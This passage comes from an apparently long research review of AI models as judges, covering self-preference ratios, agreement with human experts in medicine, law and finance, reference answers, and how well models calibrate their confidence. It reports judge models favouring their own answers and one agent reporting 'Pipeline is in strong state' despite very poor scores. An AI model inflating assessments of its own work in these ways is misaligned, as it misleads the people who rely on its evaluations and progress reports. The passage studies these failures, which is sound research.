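| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |

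A judge's ratio in one subject poorly predicts its ratio in another. Llama 4 Maverick favours its own code but judges its own medical answers more harshly than other models'. Qwen3-235B favours itself on instructions and medical advice, but not on code. GPT-5's ratio for instructions is uncertain because it failed only 32 instruction criteria, seven of which it wrongly marked as passed.

### What a ratio of 20 means

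A very high ratio can come from rare errors. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of the tests that its own programs fail and 0.1% of the tests that other models' programs fail. The ratio is 20, yet the judge still catches 98% of its own failures. If a second judge's rates are 80% and 60%, its ratio is only 1.33, but its favouritism affects 20 in every 100 failed tests, compared with about two for the first judge.

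On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures (128 of 337) and 1.9% of other families' failures. The 38.0% is much worse than the invented 2%, but GPT-5 failed so few tests that the 128 false passes add only about two percentage points to its overall pass rate. Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 77.8% of its own failures and 57.9% of other families'. That 20-point gap is larger than gpt-oss-120B's 17-point gap, even though the ratio between the two rates is more than four times as high for gpt-oss-120B.

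The ratio also has a ceiling. On IFEval, Gemma-3-27B wrongly passed 87.6% of other families' failures, so its ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.14 even if it had passed every failure of its own. Many judges were this lenient on IFEval, which is one reason the ratios there look modest.

The same leniency is hard to see in accuracy figures. The models' answers met about 90% of the IFEval criteria, so a judge that marked every criterion as met would have been about 90% accurate. Gemma-3-27B was 89% accurate. GPT-5 was most accurate on code, at 97%, but its ratio was also highest there. It caught nearly all of the other models' failures, so the ones it missed in its own programs stand out.

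More reasoning can raise both a judge's accuracy and its self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues turned on reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, and its self-preference ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6.

### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to spot?

A strong model's faulty programs may contain subtler errors than a weak model's, so any judge would miss more of them. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues sorted every model's answers by the twelve judges' average accuracy on them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 among programs where the judges averaged 50% to 70% accuracy, and 7 where they averaged 70% to 80%. Difficulty explains more of gpt-oss-120B's ratio, which drops from 5.97 to 1.1 where the judges averaged 50% to 60% and to 2.0 where they averaged 60% to 70%. Neither of these lower figures is distinguishable from 1.

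A stricter check used only the tests that GPT-5 and one other model had both failed. GPT-5 was 7.1 times as likely to pass its own failing program as to pass gpt-oss-120B's, 5.5 times as likely as to pass Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely as to pass Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison covers 209 to 247 tests, so the ratios are rough, but all three are clearly above 1.

This check doesn't rule out repeated mistakes, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. Even so, the effect is much larger than the one that remained on code in Roytburg and colleagues' matched control, which used older models and pairwise comparisons.

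The researchers also tested three features of the answers. The ratio rose with length on code, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs to 5.32 for the longest. It rose only slightly on medical advice and not at all on instructions. Predictability and self-recognition were tested only on the nine judges with publicly available weights:

| | Instructions | Code | Medical advice |
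|---|---|---|---|
| Most predictable quarter of answers | 0.94 | 1.48 | 1.03 |
| Own answers that the judge recognised | 1.16 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| Own answers that it didn't recognise | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Only the code figures favour recognition over familiarity as an explanation. On instructions, recognition makes almost no difference. Neither test explains GPT-5's ratio, the highest in the study, because GPT-5 wasn't among the nine judges.

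### How far the bias moves a medical score

On HealthBench, GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, compared with how it treated all twelve models on average. That wouldn't have changed which model came first, because GPT-5 was already eight points ahead of gpt-oss-120B. But Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B were only two points apart, and a bonus of that size would decide which of two models that close ranked higher. The smallest Gemma model gave itself nearly 11 extra points.

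Undeserved passes made up about 2% of all criteria for both GPT-5's own answers and other families' answers, so few of GPT-5's extra points can have come from them. Unless the criteria involved carried unusual weight, GPT-5 must have gained mainly by wrongly failing other families' answers more often than its own. The self-preference ratio counts only undeserved passes, so it does not measure this kind of favouritism.

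Judges' bias toward their own answers was stronger on some topics. Pombal and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the odds of a judge wrongly crediting an answer rose when the answer was its own. The increase was 2.2 times as large for criteria about emergency referrals as for criteria without a theme, 2.1 times as large for global health and 1.5 times as large for complex responses. The estimate for communication was 6.5 times, but the interval runs from 1.1 to 38, so only the direction is reliable. For criteria that describe a fault, the effect was small, at 1.08 times.

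No program can decide whether a reply was tactful enough, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges from the study as the standard for all the HealthBench results. The five were Gemma-3-27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If gpt-oss-120B rates its own replies too favorably, its vote makes those ratings more likely to count as correct. When the researchers left each judge's family out of the vote, gpt-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other judges' ratios hardly changed.

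Leaving out one model family doesn't remove errors that all the judges share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench criteria on which a specialised judging model was wrong. Three general language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A large majority of judges can therefore be wrong. Qwen3-235B agreed with the five-judge vote on 94% of criteria, but it scored only 0.68 on balanced F1 in a separate HealthBench test against physicians' verdicts. Balanced F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and a judge can't score well by neglecting the rarer verdict.

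### Comparing judges with human experts

Many studies report how often a judge and an expert give the same verdict, but some of that agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 medical studies. In one of them, the judge and experts agreed on 80% of cases but kappa was only 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases.

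Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, and found that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points below raw agreement. Some judges moved up to 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a good result on general conversation doesn't show that a judge is suitable for, say, accountancy.

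Even kappa can't separate a poor judge from a subject on which experts disagree. For that, we need the agreement among the humans as well. Several recent studies measured both:

- *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had judges rate models' attempts to discover scientific laws.
- *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used questions about statutes, each with an official answer.
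- *What Users Cannot See* (2026) covered replies to people seeking emotional support.
- *BenGER* (2026) used problems in German law.
- *InsightPro* (2026) covered ideas for new research in twelve fields.
- *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used reports by automated research systems.

| Material | Measure | Judge with humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws | Kappa | 0.77–0.84 | 0.62–0.91 |
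| Questions about statutes | Kappa | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Emotional support | Kappa | 0.63–0.72 | 0.40–0.80 |
| German law | Correlation | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Research ideas | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Research reports | Same verdict | 68% | 58% |

The rows use different measures, so comparisons are most useful within a row. (The judge's kappa for statutes is calculated from the published counts of matching and differing verdicts.) Agreement is highest on scientific laws and statutes, where the humans also agree well. On statutes, the judge still agreed with the humans clearly less than they agreed with each other. It rejected answers that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, often because a correct answer lacked detail, and accepted answers they rejected in only 0.9%.

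In the last two rows, the judge agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other, but this doesn't mean it is better than an expert. There were only ten pairs of research reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. GPT-6 Astra judged research ideas that it had also generated. The correlation supports using it to rank ideas from that sample, but can't show whether it scored all of them too high or too low. A weaker judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached a correlation of 0.43.

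Comparisons with an average of expert ratings need extra care. On emotional support, the two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 for one of the three qualities they rated, yet both judges reached at least 0.63 against the experts' average. Averaging cancels some of each expert's individual tendencies, so the average is easier to agree with than either expert. *What Users Cannot See* warns against treating this result as a success for the judges.

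*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than its comparison supports. Sixteen experts rated advice on business decisions, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was 0.158. The judge's correlation with the sixteen experts' average was much higher, and the paper concludes that the judge matches expert opinion more consistently than one expert matches another. But the judge's correlation should be compared with about 0.34, which is how well any one expert should correlate with the average of the other fifteen if the experts' ratings are equally noisy measures of the same quality.

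### Medicine and mental health

On medical tasks, judges do best when the questions are narrow. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues compared raw agreement in 13 studies and found a median of 0.83. An ensemble of four judges reached 0.96 on multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines, but agreement was 0.73 for mental health counselling and 0.66 for fine distinctions between medical terms. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports the same split, with 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex ones such as diagnosis and safety.

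Physicians also disagree about the complex cases. When one physician's verdicts were scored against another's, the F1 scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. Part of the judges' lower agreement on diagnosis must therefore come from disagreement among the physicians themselves.

The standard used to measure a judge's reliability can matter more than the choice of judge. In one study from the healthcare review, a judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Matching at least one expert is the easier standard because, when several experts disagree, almost any verdict will match one of theirs.

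A high average can also hide a specific weakness. In another study from the review, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered them. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a similar problem with open questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a kappa of 0.649 with medical experts, but the judge models often missed errors that the reference answer didn't cover. They relied more on how closely the wording matched that answer, while the experts concentrated on clinically relevant errors.

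A judge's measured reliability also depends on which humans provide the ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with experts and paid crowd workers who had rated the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the judges agreed with the experts far more than the crowd workers did. A study that used only the crowd workers' ratings would have made these judges look worse than they were. On fluency, however, both the judges and the crowd workers agreed with the experts less than chance would predict.

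### Law

When legal essays are graded, an average score can hide a dispute about what deserves credit. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The examiner who gave it 1 point thought it had omitted the decisive provision, an exception for people acting in good faith. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it between 5.5 and 6 points. Two of the models also noted the omission but penalized it less. The models' scores are close to the human average of 5.3, although no human examiner gave a score near it. Agreement among models can make them look more reliable than human examiners without resolving what the examiners disagree about.

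On German law, the judge's correlation of 0.64 isn't directly comparable to the human figure of 0.69, because the human figure is an intraclass correlation, which also falls when graders differ in severity. The judge's kappa for pass/fail decisions was only 0.40, and the judge failed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human grader. Both results are rough because the sample was 15 model-written answers.

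*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, also found that a model's grades differed substantially from human examiners' grades. The models taking the exam could extract dates and parties with over 97% accuracy in the best case, but averaged below 40% on legal analysis. A judge with the same weakness would struggle to grade the legal analysis, which is the most important part of the essay.

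### Finance, consulting and the sciences

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests the same judges in four professional subjects. Experts with relevant degrees or equivalent experience wrote tasks that call for a report of several pages, with 15 to 60 criteria per task. They then marked reports by OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how well four judges matched the experts' verdicts, measured by macro-F1 out of 100.

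| Judge | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 90.2 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no reasoning | 85.0 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.9 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 |

GPT-5 scored 25 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick as a judge in physics but 4 points lower in finance, where Llama 4 Maverick had the best score of any judge tested. A developer who chose a judge by its overall score would miss this variation. However, the published half of the dataset has only about ten tasks per subject, so a few awkward tasks could account for some of the differences.

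The experts' marking is unlikely to be the main source of the judges' errors here. When two other experts in each field repeated part of the marking, agreement was very high (multi-rater kappa of 0.91). Wang and colleagues don't break that figure down by subject, though, so chemistry and finance might still have less certain criteria than physics.

In this setting, the judge's reliability depended much more on a report's subject than on which model wrote it. The judge, o3, showed only a small preference for its own reports. At high reasoning effort, it credited them with 2.0 percentage points more of the criteria than the experts did, compared with 0.5 points more for DeepSeek-R1's reports and 0.8 for Grok 4's.

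### Judges struggle with questions they can't answer

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sudoku, which anyone who knows the rules can check in a minute. For many professional questions, though, the only way to check an answer is to work it out again.

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that solve more problems also judge more accurately. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same link within a single model by comparing the questions it could answer with those it couldn't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all of them, and three annotators marked each answer correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

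One question concerns a two-year telephone lease that costs $21,000 in total and starts on 1 April. The expense for the year to 31 December is nine months' worth, or $7,875. A judge that overlooks the start date will calculate a full year's expense, $10,500, then approve that answer and reject the correct one.

Five of the models then acted as judges, trying to pick the correct answer from pairs in which exactly one was correct. They judged with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with an expert's answer as the reference. The table shows their agreement with the human annotators, measured by kappa.

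| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did far worse on questions it couldn't answer, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. Grading one answer at a time was even harder. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the rest.

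Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges wrongly approved their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, especially without a reference answer from an expert. Part of that gap is probably due to question difficulty rather than self-preference, since a model's own errors are all on questions it couldn't answer.

These judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer many more finance questions. The result should still matter when a developer uses an older or cheaper judge to evaluate a stronger model, since the stronger model will answer questions that the judge can't.

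### What a reference answer changes

Giving the judge an expert's answer restores most of the lost agreement. GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer rises from 0.30 to 0.83. Some of this improvement is expected, because the human annotators also had the expert's answer when marking. If that answer contained a mistake, the judge and the annotators could both repeat it.

The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached an average kappa of 0.69 with expert references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. The average was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately falsified one. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 reference answers supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right result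 by faulty reasoning.

Judges tend to give incorrect answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) found this in tests across three languages, reported in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the new verdicts generally matched human ones.

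A reference answer helps a judge less when many different answers would be acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge of short answers reached 91.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) with a reference, against 64.5% without one. Part of that gain is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. When the judge looked for errors in summaries, a reference summary led it to flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

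References also have gaps. Suppose the question is which countries border Switzerland, and the reference lists only France, Germany and Italy. A judge that relies on it may mark down an answer that also includes Austria and Liechtenstein. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes this problem and points out that averaging several judges can't solve it, because they all use the same incomplete reference. Incomplete answers are also hard to grade. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the correct answers but matched the human grades on only 68.7% of 330 answers under a strict count. Agreement was 83.9% under a lenient count, which treated incomplete answers as correct.

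A judge also doesn't always follow the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told judges to grade by them. The judges often failed to do so when the reference contradicted what they had learned in training. This is a failure to follow instructions, but it can be useful when the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge correctly overrule a falsified reference. But a judge may just as readily overrule a correct reference that conflicts with something false it learned in training.

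Detailed criteria can serve the same purpose as a reference answer. In *ProfBench*, physics was the hardest of the four subjects for GPT-5 to write about, and its reports received only 49.3% of the available credit. Yet it also judged physics best, with a score of 90.2. If a criterion states the value a report should reach, the judge only has to find that value in the report, not derive it.

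## Do models know which tasks they are good at?

A judge model evaluates a finished answer, but people often need to know whether a model is likely to succeed before they give it a legal question or a week's programming. Asking the model takes little effort, and early results were encouraging. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could give well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Developers have since trained chatbots on human feedback. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that training made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because it tends to reward confident replies.

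### Calibration and discrimination

Besides good calibration, a model's stated confidence needs good *discrimination*, meaning it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Fleming and Lau call this sensitivity. AUROC measures it, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 law questions, and states 80% confidence every time. It gets 95 of the history questions and 65 of the law questions right, or 80% overall. Its overall calibration is perfect, but its confidence is 15 points too low in history and 15 points too high in law. Its AUROC is 0.5, because the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

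Now suppose the model states 95% confidence for every history question and 65% for every law question. It is calibrated in both subjects, and its overall AUROC rises to about 0.73. Within each subject, the AUROC is still 0.5 because the model's confidence doesn't vary. A model can therefore get a respectable overall AUROC just by stating lower confidence in the harder subject, which wouldn't help a lawyer decide which of its legal answers to check.

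Researchers also use two other statistics. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It is zero for both versions of this model, so it doesn't show the improvement. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and here it falls from 0.16 to 0.14. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

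### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on several kinds of question. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. On science and reading questions, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

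Psychologists call this pattern the *hard–easy effect*, and people show it too. It appears whenever difficulty changes accuracy more than it changes confidence. If accuracy drops from 95% on easy questions to 60% on hard ones, while confidence drops only from 90% to 80%, the model is 5 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones. The nine-point average depends on the mix of questions, so a test with more science and fewer puzzles would have produced a smaller average.

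Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and a minimum age. The models also estimated the chance that their guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers could calculate from official life tables. The models were overconfident for the one-year range, where their average confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%, but underconfident for the 20-year range, where the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Over the whole test, five reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5%, close to their score of 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

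*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and found that calibration also varied by question type. Some questions needed spatial reasoning, some needed exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types. Five models had worse Brier scores than 0.1875, the score a model would get by guessing blindly among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

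The paper stresses that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Its main example is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most accurate model, and Claude Opus 4.6, supposedly the best calibrated, both had a Brier score of 0.103.

### Where confidence is most informative

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination by subject. Cacioli sorted 1,500 MMLU questions into six groups of 250, then asked 33 models to answer each question and give a confidence from 0 to 100.

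| Group | Average AUROC | Models for which it was highest | Models for which it was lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 | 0 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

Difficulty doesn't explain the order in any simple way. The models were least accurate on the applied questions, at 82.8%, but their confidence was most informative there. Only the applied group's lead over the groups other than factual recall is statistically secure. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also found that confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four open models it tested on trivia questions.

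A single model can show much larger differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, about chance, on natural science, a gap that can't be seen in its overall AUROC of 0.712. But these subject-by-subject profiles are mostly too unstable to use. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's profile on one half correlated at only about 0.16 with its profile on the other. Strong models make so few errors that each group of questions contains little evidence of whether they are less confident when they are wrong.

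How a model is asked also matters. Twenty of the models had taken another test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their discrimination on that test had a rank correlation of zero with their discrimination on MMLU. Cacioli's first version mistakenly described GPT-oss-120B as having an unusual profile because 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence values were 50s that the analysis software had filled in. Without them, the model's AUROC was 0.80, among the best.

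Not every study finds a subject effect. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell as models got smaller and questions more specialised, but discrimination stayed about the same. That comparison used the best-performing method for each model and dataset, which could hide some variation. Calibration and discrimination can also fail on different subjects. *I-CALM* (2026) found that the older GPT-4o mini was notably worse calibrated on law and engineering than on most other subjects.

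### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Confidence might be the wrong thing to ask about. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, borrowed six other ratings from cognitive appraisal theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people evaluate their situation. After each task, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10:

- *Competence*: how much effort it had spent, how well it understood the task, and how able it was to solve it.
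- *Affect*: how pleasant the task was, how it affected the model's self-esteem, and whether it helped or hindered the model's goals.
- *Confidence*: how sure it was that the answer was correct.

The researchers used these ratings only as possible predictors of failure, and did not claim that a model finds anything pleasant. They tested twelve models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT 5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 38 tasks in eight domains such as coding, maths and languages. Each domain had a standard and a hard set of tasks. They reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

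For most models, effort or ability predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUROC points for proprietary models and 8.4 for open ones. On the hard tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage, because picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results can't produce a loss. A better test is to combine all seven ratings and predict failure on questions that weren't used to fit the combination. The researchers' best method beat confidence alone on this test, with average gains of 5 to 17 points. Effort contributed most to these predictions, while each affective rating added little by itself.

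For GPT 5.2 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, confidence rather than effort was the best predictor in the most domains. When the researchers grouped tasks by the kind of thinking they required, effort was usually the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while ability or confidence was more often the best on factual recall tasks. This makes sense, since recalling a date takes little effort whether the date is right or wrong. Failure was also easier to predict on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks, even with the best rating for each. The results by subject fit this pattern less well, because confidence was most often the best predictor on the hard coding and maths tasks, which surely require reasoning.

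Bhattacharyya and colleagues also call effort better calibrated than confidence. On the hard tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence was 49 points too high when read as a probability, against 6 points for its effort. For GPT 5.2 mini, the figures were 37 and 26. But effort ratings aren't probabilities, so the researchers reversed them and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and the size of the gap depends on that conversion. Effort's better discrimination is stronger evidence in its favor, because rescaling can't produce it.

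### What the seven ratings have in common

Seven ratings are useful only if they don't all measure the same thing. To check this, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few hidden factors that could explain why ratings rise and fall together.

The ratings from most of the larger models, including GPT 5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, formed two factors. One contained effort, understanding, ability and confidence, and the other contained the three affective ratings, as the psychological theory predicts. The ratings from GPT-OSS-20B and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B formed only one factor, though effort still moved in the opposite direction to the other ratings. Even that reversal was absent in Llama-3.2-3B and both 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, which may have been giving high or low numbers regardless of the question.

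Size doesn't fully explain the number of factors, since the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B had two and the reasoning version had one. A neat structure also doesn't show that the ratings are true, because a model could learn from human writing that people who feel able also feel confident.

### Declining to answer

In another experiment, six of the models were allowed to decline hard questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32.2%. This rose to 35.2% when it first rated its confidence, 39.4% when it rated its expected effort, and 41.5% when it rated confidence, effort and ability. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever declined, and its accuracy stayed close to 52%.

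A model can again raise its average by avoiding a difficult subject rather than the questions within it that it would get wrong. When Claude rated its confidence first, it could identify facts it didn't know but not maths problems it couldn't solve. It declined 58% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest was 44%, twice its normal 22%. It also declined 36% of a set of very hard maths questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 2.2%, no better than the 4.1% it scored on the full set.

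### Forecasts by coding agents

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software repair tasks. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task and the existing code or after reading the finished repair.

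| Model | Actual success | Estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the repair didn't help any of the models tell success from failure. It may have made them worse at it, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the model from how hard the task was. Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates by up to 15 points. Self-preference can't explain the overconfidence, because the models also overrated repairs by other companies' models, and Gemini rated GPT's repairs above its own.

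Models overestimate themselves less on easier tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their success rates on command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, they overestimated by 15 and 41 points, another case of the hard–easy effect. Agents can also stay optimistic despite poor results. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

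### Do newer models do better?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. All of them were overconfident. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. A newer model can even be worse than older ones from the same family. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest (worst) Brier score of all fifteen models, including both Gemini 2.5 models.

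Discrimination can improve because a model doubts its errors more or because it stops making the errors it was sure of. Cacioli separated the two by looking at questions that an older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Between Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771. The newer model answered 82.6% of those questions correctly, but it was not much better at detecting its own errors and was still about 91% confident in its new mistakes.

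AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence in the rest fell from 89% to 81%. Some fall is likely anyway, because the comparison starts from answers with unusually high confidence. However, the same method found no fall between Opus 4.5 and 4.7, so most of the earlier fall is probably real. AUROC stopped rising after Opus 4.5, although accuracy continued to improve.

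### Knowing the questions or knowing oneself

A model's forecast can be informative because the model knows its own strengths or because it knows which questions are hard for everyone. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate these two explanations. They asked 20 models for a yes-or-no answer on whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then compared the models in pairs. If Claude and Gemini know their own strengths, Claude should do better on the questions where it says yes and Gemini says no.

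Differences in confidence had almost no link to differences in performance. The average correlation was 0.037 on factual questions and 0.025 on olympiad maths, and it disappeared for models with similar overall accuracy. Some correlation remained on one maths benchmark, but the reasoning models there were often solving the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting also found that, in six of seven comparisons, the average answer of all 20 models predicted a model's success better than that model's own repeated answers did. That result alone is weaker evidence, because averaging removes the quirks of individual models. Yes-or-no answers may also miss small differences in confidence.

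Other studies have found similar results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested small agents on simulated household tasks. Early in an attempt, the agents' confidence separated tasks they would complete from tasks they wouldn't with an AUROC of about 0.83. It was worse at separating good from bad attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.61 in one set of results and 0.46 in the other. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that large models also predict how AI assistants behave in general, rather than their own tendencies.

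The effort ratings are some evidence that models know which tasks they are good at. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and that reported effort still predicted failure after they controlled for an outside rating of difficulty. But a lower average for larger models doesn't show that any model knows which questions it is good at.

### When a bad probability is still useful

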